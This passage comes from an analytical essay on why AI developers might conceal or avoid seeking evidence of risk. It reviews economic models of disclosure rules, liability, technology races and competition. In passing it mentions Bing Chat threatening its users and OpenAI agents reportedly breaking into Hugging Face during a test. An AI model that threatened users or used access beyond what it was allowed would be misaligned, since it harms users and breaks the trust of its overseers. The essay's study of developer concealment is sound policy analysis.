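$$\int_0^{s}[\pi(h)-\pi(s)]\,f(h)\,dh$$

without one. Here $\pi$ is profit, $f$ describes how likely each level of harm is, and $s$ is the harm that customers expect from a silent firm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the gain is always larger without the duty.

They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Voluntary disclosure can be better because firms test more and so have more good news to report, which leads customers to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. But it doesn't lead firms to disclose more dangers. In the example, customers hear of no dangers under either rule, because no firm looks for them when disclosure is mandatory, and firms that find them keep quiet when it is voluntary.

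The model leaves out a reason to test, because its firms cannot repair what they find. A real developer might test to prevent an expensive accident, whatever the disclosure rule. The model also leaves out rivals, so testing costs its firms money but cannot make them lose a race.

An obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would solve the problem if regulators knew which tests to demand. In practice such rules are limited, and a firm can pass every required test without learning about other risks. In their examples, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is toxic.

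Liability can also change the result. Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule no longer matters if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers expect compensation, so they do not care about the risk, and the firm wants to know the harm to set its price. This holds only if the firm can afford to pay and victims can trace their injuries to its product.

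### When regulators can act only after release

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. If the firm spends a fraction $p$ of its resources on investigating, it discovers the harm with probability $p$. The more it investigates, the less likely it is to finish the product. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If the harm is known, the regulator can fine the firm or ban the product. Otherwise, it can investigate or try to ban the product without proof.

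The firm chooses $p$ to maximise

$$F(1-p)\,[\,pK+(1-p)U\,]$$

where $F(1-p)$ is its chance of finishing the product, $K$ is its expected profit if the harm is known by then, and $U$ is its expected profit if the harm is still unknown. In the simplest case, the chance of finishing equals the share of resources spent on development. The firm then investigates only if $K$ is more than twice $U$. Suppose $K$ is 60. If the regulator usually tolerates untested products, so that $U$ is 50, the firm spends nothing on investigation. If bans are so likely that $U$ is only 10, it spends 40 per cent of its resources on it.

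The prospect of regulation therefore makes a firm look for harm when the product seems dangerous enough for the regulator to ban it without proof, and when the fine for a proven harm would still leave some profit. The regulator's own investigation must also be limited, or the firm could wait for its results. When the expected harm is small, the regulator lets unproven products stay on the market, so evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. In the model, no combination of fines, bans and investigative budgets will then make the firm look for harm. Very large fines also stop it from looking when the product is more dangerous, because avoiding a ban gains it nothing if the fine takes all of its profit.

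Figueroa and colleagues calculated how much investigation the best available regulation could induce for a product worth 2 in total, 1 to the firm and 1 to customers. At an expected harm of 1.49, a planner who controlled both sides would have the firm spend 40 per cent of its resources on investigation. Under the best regulation, the firm spends nothing, because the bans needed to make it investigate would do more damage than they prevented. At an expected harm of 1.65, bans become worthwhile and the firm spends 38 per cent.

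When a second firm enters the model and the winner takes the whole market, each firm investigates less than a monopolist would because it fears falling behind. In a numerical example, a monopolist spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigation. With two competitors, neither spends anything when luck has little influence on who wins. When luck matters a great deal, each spends about 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm rises to 52 per cent, slightly above the monopolist's. A race therefore discourages investigation most when a small delay will almost certainly make a firm lose.

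The model assumes that findings become public automatically, so firms cannot conceal them. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that if firms could withhold findings, regulators would be more suspicious and readier to ban products. They think this could make firms investigate either more or less.

### How AI developers can avoid evidence

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) drew on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four ways AI developers could obstruct evidence of risk. One is to influence which research takes place and how. Figueroa and colleagues recount that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, but did not provide them and later disbanded the team. Whatever the reason, this prevented the team from producing some evidence. It was wilful ignorance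 only if managers feared what the team would find, and corner-cutting if they just wanted the computers for products.

A developer can also run a test that reveals very little. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate markets where sellers choose the test. A company that knows only that its product passed has no worrying score to disclose.

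Another practice Ezell and Bucknall describe is controlling who sees the information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft web assistant that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Such a report could have helped other developers avoid the same problem.

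A company can instead attack the credibility of evidence that is already public. Casper and colleagues describe how industries did this in the debates over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, promoting biased science and insisting that there was too little evidence to act. The remaining practice that Ezell and Bucknall identify is to avoid acknowledging a risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most publicly acknowledge no risks from AI. Some may manage the risks well without saying so, since companies that report get little credit and may attract criticism. Others may never have looked for risks, and outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart.

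### Does liability discourage the search?

Lawyers have a similar worry about negligence, the rule that a company must pay for harm it causes by taking too little care. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main form of liability for developers of general-purpose AI models. But he expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage these developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover them. Casper and colleagues see the Grimshaw case, a lawsuit over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as a precedent that gives developers a reason to suppress documents about dangers, because proof that a company knew of a hazard greatly weakens its position in court.

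Courts can, however, treat the failure to test as negligence in itself. A company with no safety results would then have to explain why a careful developer would not have produced any. This makes skipping tests less attractive, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose that, in the opening example with customers who ignore test results, courts raised the penalty for an untested danger from 50 to 100, the same as for a concealed one. Skipping the test would still be worth 54, more than either kind of testing, because accidents reveal the danger only one time in five. A scrupulous developer would choose to test only if the penalty exceeded about 208, which a small company could not pay.

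Someone who sues over a missing test must also show which test the developer should have run and that it would have revealed the danger. That is hard when the risk is new and the industry has no standard test for it. Ramakrishnan proposes that when an AI model does something closely analogous to a crime, courts should let the case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The proposal would be most useful against a developer with no records, because victims would not need to find an incriminating document. But he thinks liability alone is not enough and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate risks.

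Some authors think developers have more to gain from records than this suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public and independently verified safety information would protect developers in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting how they manage risks could reduce developers' costs as well as make AI safer. Both arguments are most persuasive for a developer that expects good results.

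Executives can also stay ignorant of what their own staff know. According to Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), a new Connecticut law makes this harder by requiring large AI developers to send their directors quarterly summaries of internal reports of catastrophic risk.

### The incurious and the liars

In the 100 imaginary races described earlier, a concealer beat an equally skilled scrupulous developer 65 times, because the scrupulous developer stopped whenever it found a danger. About 20 of those wins involved a hidden danger in the concealer's product. If exposure came in time to undo a quarter of those 20, the concealer would still have about 60 wins.

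In the concealer's place, a developer that never looks for harm would also win the 30 races in which its rival stops. If skipping the tests saves enough time to win 60 per cent of the other 70, it has 72 wins in all. About 22 of them involve a dangerous product, and if accidents undo a fifth of these, 68 wins remain. The race therefore favours this developer more than the concealer, but mostly because skipping the tests saves time. If it saved none, this developer would finish with about 61 wins, hardly more than the concealer.

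When customers or regulators insist on seeing test results, a developer who hides the bad ones does better than one who doesn't look for harm, because it still has good results to publish. A race to sell a product that nobody may use without safety data should therefore favour developers who lie. Developers who don't look should do better if customers hardly ask about safety.

Rivals can also make it risky for a developer not to look for harm, because they can test its product themselves. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that a company gains by showing that a competitor's product breaks a safety standard and getting it taken off the market. They find that relying on such tests works best in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality. A regulator that tests products itself gives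 competitors less reason to do so. Not looking protects a developer only if nobody else looks, and a rival can test a product on sale far more easily than it can obtain a company's private files.

The share of its findings that a developer discloses does not show whether it avoided looking for harm. A company that found two dangers and disclosed both has a perfect record, even if it avoided finding ten more. Researchers would also need to know which tests the company considered and rejected, how much it spent on testing, and whether it stopped any tests after a bad early result. Emails rejecting a proposed study may be the best evidence of wilful ignorance, but outsiders seldom see them without a court order.

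The speed of a company's response to an accident can reveal concealment. It may also help to distinguish concealers from companies that never looked for harm, since those companies will need time to run their first tests. A change in the law could help to make the same distinction for whole industries. If a new duty to disclose leads companies to report more dangers and test as much as before, they were probably concealing what they found. If they test less instead, they apparently prefer not to know about the dangers.

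An independent laboratory could help distinguish wilful ignorance from corner-cutting by offering developers a free test that would not delay the launch. A company that had skipped testing only to save time and money should accept. Refusal would suggest another motive, though it might be a legitimate one, such as protecting trade secrets.

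## How does a close rival change the choice?

In the earlier calculation, a close rival made hiding a danger more attractive by cutting the developer's chance of winning after disclosure from 30 to 10 per cent. Those figures were invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. Formal models of technology races help to show when a close rival matters, but most are about corner-cutting rather than concealment, so we have to check what developers can know and hide in each one.

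### The price of a small delay

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) devised a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later papers respond to it. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

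Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety level to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

$$s-\Delta\le s(1-e),\quad\text{or}\quad s\le \Delta/e$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this. If each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster ($e = 1$), a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses to be 80 per cent safe, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses to be 10 per cent safe.

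Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximal enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams' capabilities are public. With five teams, the risk is at least 60 per cent in all three cases.

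Emery, Park and Trager object in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that in this model the slightest advantage guarantees winning the race. In their own model, a better performance only makes winning more likely, and a number they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds. If everyone's capabilities are published, developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners to get ahead. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, and it is often safer when luck matters more.

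Decisiveness also determines how much a developer loses by stopping to repair a fault. Suppose a developer with a lead of $d$ months wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-md})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ is decisiveness. The repair takes three months, so a developer that discloses a danger goes from one month ahead to two months behind. As before, the prize is worth 100, and the developer loses 5 by disclosing and 100 if exposed. The table shows the chance of exposure below which a developer with no conscience does better by hiding the danger.

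| | Rival one month behind | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Luck matters a lot ($m=0.2$) | 20% | 17% |
| Small leads decide the race ($m=2$) | 91% | 5% |

When luck matters a lot, a close rival makes almost no difference to whether a developer discloses a danger. When small leads decide the race, a close rival would make a developer hide almost any danger, even if it would otherwise disclose nearly all of them. In such a race, companies that are nearly level are the most tempted to hide evidence, while a developer six months behind has little to gain from hiding it because it has practically no chance of winning either way.

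A rival can even make a developer release something it would prefer nobody to build. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

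An invented example shows how releasing a dangerous product can be rational. Two firms are racing to release a product. If it succeeds, the winner gains 60 and the loser gains nothing. If it causes a disaster, each firm loses 100. The chance of disaster is 40 per cent whoever wins, so winning is worth −4 on average and letting the rival win is worth −40. Now suppose one firm discovers late that its own product has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Releasing it is worth −36, which is still better than the −40 from letting the rival win. The firm would therefore release it anyway, which gives it a motive to hide the bad news from anyone who could stop it.

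### Rushing, or letting a rival find out

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or wait one period. Releasing a product shows everyone whether it is safe, and an unsafe one can be withdrawn. A firm that waits can run a private test, which may miss a danger. But if its rival releases now and that product proves safe, the rival keeps more than half of the later market.

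Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each period from the whole market, while a dangerous one costs its makers 200. The two firms' products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are safe is 60 per cent. The test always detects a danger, and a firm that goes first keeps 75 per cent of the later market. The table shows what one firm can expect to earn over the two periods.

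| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 30 | 15 |
| Firm releases now | 25 | 20 |

Both firms wait and earn 30 if each expects the other to wait, but both rush and earn 20 if each expects the other to rush. They rush even though a test would have given them all the information they needed. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out, and a mistaken belief about the rival is enough to start it.

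Firms can also wait too long. Suppose tests reveal nothing and the firm that releases first keeps only 55 per cent of the later market. A firm would then earn 27 by waiting while its rival's customers find out whether the product is safe, compared with 20 by releasing at the same time. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, this kind of free-riding replaces rushing as the main problem. When the risk is high enough, no firm releases early, whether or not the firms compete.

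In this model, a firm whose test reveals a danger never releases its product, because the harm is always discovered and costs the firm 200. But suppose the harm could stay hidden, and the product earned 100 whenever it did. A firm without competitors would release a product it knew to be dangerous if the chance of discovery was below one in three.

### Restraint when progress is hidden

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines when two firms would hold back purely out of self-interest.

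Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of its own progress and falls by $\beta$ for each unit of its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

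In the simplest version, disaster arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the extra profit from racing outweighs the risk even when both firms race, so they do not keep to pacing. If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, a firm would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so they do not both race forever. Between these limits, each firm does what it expects the other to do, whether that is pacing or racing.

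Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by about 49 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 26 per cent ($\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.3$). Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 20 per cent a year. The limits are then disaster rates of 5 and 20 per cent a year. At a disaster rate of 10 per cent, pacing together is worth 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit, and racing together is worth 5 times that profit. But a firm that slows alone gives up part of its lead and gets only a short period of safety in return.

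So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use and test models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay $L$ between a model's development and its release. Rivals see the model only when it is released, and only then does it start to earn money and create risk. With a delay of one year, a firm can secretly switch from pacing to racing and gain half a year of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but that only stops the gap from growing.

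With a constant disaster rate, the value of cheating in this way is

$$B(L)=\int_0^{L}e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^{\infty}e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. The first part covers the time when the cheat's new models are on the market but its rival's models still date from before the discovery. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it reflects the lead that the cheat keeps. Pacing survives only if $B(L)$ is no greater than the value of pacing together, which is $1/[r-g(\alpha-\beta)]$. Both values leave out the profits that the firms earn before their current decisions can affect the market.

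With the same numbers as before, the formula gives the following results.

| Disaster rate when ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 4% a year | None |
| 6% a year | About 5 months |
| 8% a year | About 16 months |
| 10% a year | About 28 months |
| 15% a year | Almost 6 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. When the danger is very large, firms hold back even if they cannot see each other's progress, because a secret lead is worth little to a firm that may not survive to benefit from it. This holds only if the firms know how large the danger is. The model also leaves out harm from unreleased systems, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

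Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to an independent evaluator working inside the company. This would shorten the delay and could make agreements to slow down easier to keep.

But detecting a rival's stop sooner can also make firms less willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can each stop permanently, and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stop to be noticed in time. If it is usually short, each is tempted to wait until it is sure the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other's rationality only moderately, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent them from both stopping immediately, though still faster detection restores that outcome.

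### Hiding capability is not hiding harm

A developer can hide how far its capabilities have advanced, or it can hide the harm its product may do to people. The same evidence sometimes reveals both, as when a test shows that an AI model can break into a bank. But a company can also publicise its progress while hiding injuries, or publish every injury while keeping its next product secret.

Information about danger and about a rival's capability both mattered during the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that the reaction might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay while the team did more calculations, which showed that this was improbable. They add that the government favoured speed partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building its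 own bomb. Teller had shared his evidence of danger, but this uncertainty about Germany made it harder for the government to act on it.

A firm can have reason to hide its progress but reveal evidence of danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm benefits from secret progress, and both firms know the disaster rate. Suppose instead that both believe the rate is 4 per cent a year, and one discovers that it is really 10 per cent. If that firm says nothing, its rival keeps racing, and its best option is to race too, which is worth 5 times its annual profit. If it proves the danger and both firms start pacing, it gets 6.7 times its annual profit. The firm therefore wants its rival to know, though the rival might still choose to race.

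This depends on the disaster ruining the developers themselves. A delivery robot that injures pedestrians may cost its maker nothing unless someone traces the injuries to a known fault. The maker then has the reasons given earlier to hide the danger, and a close rival adds to them by making a delay more expensive. Models of shared catastrophe leave out this motive because in them the harm always reaches the firm.

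Publishing capability findings and publishing safety audits can affect a race differently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, all would slow to the longer timetable, because none could get ahead. Safety audits do not slow them, because each still gains as much from speed. Gan takes several inputs from one illustrative scenario, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two policies. Audits could still expose a hidden danger, but the model does not test this because none of its laboratories has one to hide.

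The same is true of most of these models.

| Model | What developers decide | Can a developer withhold a danger it has found? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery and colleagues | How much safety to give up for speed | No, because it chooses its level of risk and never discovers a new danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | No, because it decides once, with no later stage for a discovery |
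| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | No, because both firms know the risk |
| Gan | How much computing power to spend on research | No, because every laboratory knows the risk |
| Choi and colleagues | When to release a product | Yes, from its rival, but it will not release the product |

These models support one step in the argument about concealment. A developer loses most from a delay when its rival is close and a small lead decides the race, so that is also when it gains most by avoiding the delay that disclosure would cause. The models do not show that developers respond by hiding dangers, because most of them leave out the chance of being found out, conscience and customers' reactions. They also cannot show that concealers win, because the developers in them do not differ in honesty. Evolutionary models, in which more successful strategies spread, are better suited to that question.

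### When rivals share the flaw

Companies often use similar methods, so a danger in one product may also exist in another. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models a race in which firms can withhold such bad news from each other. The firms are considering the same project, which is good or bad for all of them. Each firm's own research may reveal that the project is bad, and the first to invest takes the reward.

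Suppose the project costs 70, returns 100 if it is good, and has an even chance of being good. If it is bad, each firm has a 50 per cent chance of finding out before it must decide whether to invest. One firm publishes its failures and the other hides them, but so far neither has found any. The secretive firm knows that two searches have found nothing, so it puts the chance that the project is good at 80 per cent. The open firm knows the result of only one search and puts it at 67 per cent. Because the project costs 70, only the secretive firm invests.

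In this model, the race favours the firm that withholds bad news, because it learns from an open rival while giving nothing back. A firm that discovers a failure drops out, so the advantage doesn't come from selling a product it knows to be bad. When the firms can choose how much to disclose, neither discloses anything unless someone pays it to. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that a larger reward produces more disclosure on average.

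More disclosure doesn't necessarily prevent bad launches. When the firms are identical and the winner takes everything, they respond to better information by investing sooner. With the numbers above, at least one firm would eventually invest in 43 per cent of bad projects, whether firms published all their failures or none. A regulator who feared a bad launch more than the firms did might prefer secrecy, because secrecy makes firms wait. But this holds only if firms abandon projects they know are bad. If a firm would sell a dangerous product anyway, publishing its evidence might be the only way to prevent the sale.

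News about a rival can be more informative than a firm's own tests. Suppose, in the model by Choi and colleagues, that a product has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, that a test catches four in five dangerous products, and that the correlation between the two firms' risks is 0.5. A firm whose test finds nothing can lower its estimate of the danger to about 5 per cent. If it then learns that its rival's product is dangerous, its estimate rises to 23 per cent, above the original 20 per cent. A rival that hid its own danger would leave the firm and its customers with a false sense of safety.

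Drug companies seem to use information about rivals' decisions to quit. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, who found that a company becomes more likely to abandon a drug project when it sees a rival abandon one that uses similar technology, even though it now has one fewer competitor. Drug companies often announce these decisions, whereas scientists rarely learn that another laboratory has given up.

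A developer can also lose less by disclosing a flaw that its rival shares. If the rival has to make the same repair, the developer keeps its place in the race. In the basic example, its gain from hiding the danger then falls from 35 to 5, the loss from disclosure itself, provided that customers don't abandon both products. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that its rival will stop for repairs, the gain from hiding is 20.

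A close rival also makes exposure more likely. If each company has a 25 per cent chance of being found out, and exposing one leads investigators to the other, the chance that both are exposed is 44 per cent. That is above the 35 per cent limit in the basic example, so disclosure would be the better choice even if the rival ignored the warning.

But each company may hope that the other will disclose first and suffer for it. A company that discloses also needs its rival to take the warning seriously, and the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. Evidence that the rival can check in its own laboratory is therefore more useful than a public statement, though it may reveal trade secrets.

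## Do scrupulous developers lose races?

In the earlier example of 100 races between two developers, the concealer won 65. Concealers gain less in races with more developers, because if one scrupulous developer finds evidence of harm and stops, another that has found none may win.

### Delay against exposure

Suppose that half the developers in a large field are scrupulous, half are concealers, and all are equally able. Each has a chance $r$ of finding a danger late. A scrupulous developer discloses the danger, which costs it the race with probability $d$. A concealer hides it, but with probability $q$ somebody exposes the secret before the finish and puts the concealer out of the race. Everyone still in contention has the same chance of winning, so the concealers' share of the wins is

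$$\frac{1-rq}{(1-rq)+(1-rd)}$$

Concealers win more than half of the races exactly when $q<d$, that is, when hiding a danger is less likely to ruin a developer before the finish than disclosing it. The value of $r$ changes the size of the advantage but not which side has it.

The table assumes that 40 per cent of developers find a danger late. The last column shows how much less able the concealers would have to be for the two groups to win equally often. If both are still in the race, a developer with a 25 per cent handicap is 25 per cent less likely to win than a rival with no handicap.

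| Chance that disclosure costs the race ($d$) | Chance of exposure before the finish ($q$) | Concealers' share of wins | Handicap that cancels their advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | 57% | 25% |
| 100% | 90% | 52% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None needed |
| 30% | 50% | 48% | None needed |

In the second row, 43 of every 100 winners are scrupulous, 43 are concealers that found no danger, and 14 are concealers that found a danger and hid it. An investigator who checked all 100 winners' files would find concealment in only 14, and might miss that the race had favoured developers willing to conceal.

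Concealers' advantage grows with each race if new entrants resemble the previous winners, perhaps because investors back founders who remind them of the last success. In the second row, each race multiplies the ratio of concealers to scrupulous developers by four thirds, so concealers would make up 57 per cent of the field after one race and 81 per cent after five.

Finding the danger late in the race tends to make $d$ high and $q$ low. If a secret has a 5 per cent chance of coming out each month, a concealer three months from the finish has a 14 per cent chance of exposure. One two years from the finish has a 71 per cent chance, and a scrupulous rival would have two years to make up for the delay. When the developers find the danger could therefore determine which of them does better.

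The model also assumes that exposure always ends a concealer's race. If half of exposed developers carry on, a 50 per cent chance of exposure becomes only a 25 per cent chance of being stopped. Concealers then win 60 per cent of the races, and it takes a 33 per cent handicap to cancel their advantage.

### Can honesty make up for the lost time?

Concealers would carry the 25 per cent handicap in every race, whereas hiding a danger helps them only when they find one. When late dangers are rare, honesty therefore needs to bring only a small advantage. If 10 per cent of developers found a danger late instead of 40 per cent, a handicap of about 5 per cent would be enough.

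Scrupulous developers may benefit from being trusted. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can embarrass a liar, but that people known to blush have a great advantage in situations that require trust. He models problems that people can solve only by committing themselves to an action that will later seem unattractive, and a conscience is useful because it commits them. Disclosing a danger discovered late in development is one such action. A hospital choosing a surgical robot would want to know which manufacturer would report a fault found a month before launch, and might pay more to work with that manufacturer.

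The hospital, however, needs some way to tell which manufacturers conceal faults, and companies give no involuntary signs of dishonesty. Any manufacturer can publish a code of ethics, and a good record of reporting early faults is a poor guide to whether it will report late ones. If partners can recognise only half of the concealers, refusing to work with those must cut their chance of winning by 50 per cent to reduce the chances of all concealers by an average of 25 per cent.

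Honest developers may also find it easier to hire. *What price the moral high ground?* is an economic study of whether people accept lower pay for work they find morally satisfying. It finds that women choose such jobs more often than men, but that men who choose them take the same cut in pay. It also reviews earlier evidence that moral concerns influence careers, though most of this evidence is indirect or qualitative. If a scrupulous developer spends half its budget on staff, and they accept 10 per cent less pay, it saves 5 per cent of its budget. If ability rises in line with money, this saving roughly cancels the concealers' advantage when late dangers are rare, but falls well short when 40 per cent of developers find one.

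Talented people may also stay at a company whose work frightens them. A commentary by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI would end life as we know it. When asked how he could keep building it, he replied that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. The commentary also reports that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left. If safety researchers are the first to leave, a company could lose many of its most scrupulous employees without slowing much.

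*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* disputes the argument that reckless companies tend to be badly run and so are unlikely to win. The web page, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, says that recklessness and competence are separate. Its examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew about and downplayed flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were giants in highly competitive industries and still are.

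These two cases show that a company can hide a danger and remain competitive, but not how often this happens, because a small, badly run company that hid something and failed would be far less famous. Careless companies may also leave more evidence of what they hid, so the concealers that last to the end of a race should be more competent than the average concealer.

### When competition makes ethics too expensive

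Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread conduct that people usually blame on greed. He assumes that business owners value ethical behaviour but, as with most things, want less of it when their incomes fall. If one shoe manufacturer hires children because they cost less than adults, it can cut its prices. Its rivals then earn less and become less willing to pay the extra cost of employing only adults. Any that still refuse to hire children may go out of business.

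This argument combines an incentive effect with a selection effect. Another of Shleifer's examples is closer to pure selection. In some countries, senior officials auction government jobs that give the holder a chance to collect bribes. The people who expect to collect the most in bribes can bid the most, so honest candidates cannot afford the jobs. The auction therefore fills the government with corrupt officials, even if it does not make anyone more corrupt.

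Shleifer's discussion of company accounts comes closest to concealment. A company that exaggerates its earnings can push up its share price, which lets it raise money cheaply, buy other companies with its shares and attract staff with share options. This reverses the argument about talent, since the dishonest company may be the one that can afford the best people. Shleifer accepts that such companies eventually disappoint investors, but doubts that honest ones will stay independent long enough to benefit. This is another form of the condition $q<d$, because exposure helps an honest competitor only if it comes before the competitor has lost.

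Shleifer still expects competition to improve ethical behaviour in the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, enforce their rules better and may develop better ideas of what is ethical. This growth takes decades, so it can't help a developer that loses a race in three years. Shleifer thinks his other remedy, moral persuasion, works best on companies with comfortable profits, such as Nike with its valuable brand. If he is right, appeals to conscience should have more effect on a developer with a secure lead than on two developers that are level.

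Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) are more reassuring. In *The Morality of Markets*, they find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences, and they warn against condemning markets wholesale. But they add that competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profit organisations. A scrupulous developer, which gives up profit to disclose a danger, may well be one of the highly ethical suppliers that need protection.

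### Winning by underrating the danger

A dangerous product can win a race even if every developer is honest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a far-reaching step alone. If they all act on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because only one of them has to underestimate the harm.

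Suppose five developers could each release a product that would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Each estimates this value honestly, but with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the product if the estimate is above zero. Each developer has a 16 per cent chance of releasing the product, but the chance that at least one of them does is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten.

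*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the developer that releases first may be the one that most underrates the danger. It may be ahead because it spent less time on precautions it thought unnecessary.

From outside, an honestly optimistic developer looks much like a concealer. It has released a dangerous product while more cautious rivals held back, and it may have had worrying test results at the time. But it has no reason to hide those results from a regulator, because it expects the regulator to find them unimportant too. Investigators could therefore check whether the developer shared the results, and whether its private estimate of the danger matched its public one. Some cases will remain unclear.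 For example, an engineer may unknowingly withhold evidence of harm by leaving a bad result out of a report because he thinks it was a glitch.

The remedies also differ. Punishing liars would not stop the five developers in the example, because none of them is lying. If they shared their estimates and each acted on the average of all five, the chance of a release would fall from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent, assuming their errors were independent. Concealers would undermine this remedy by reporting estimates that were too favourable.

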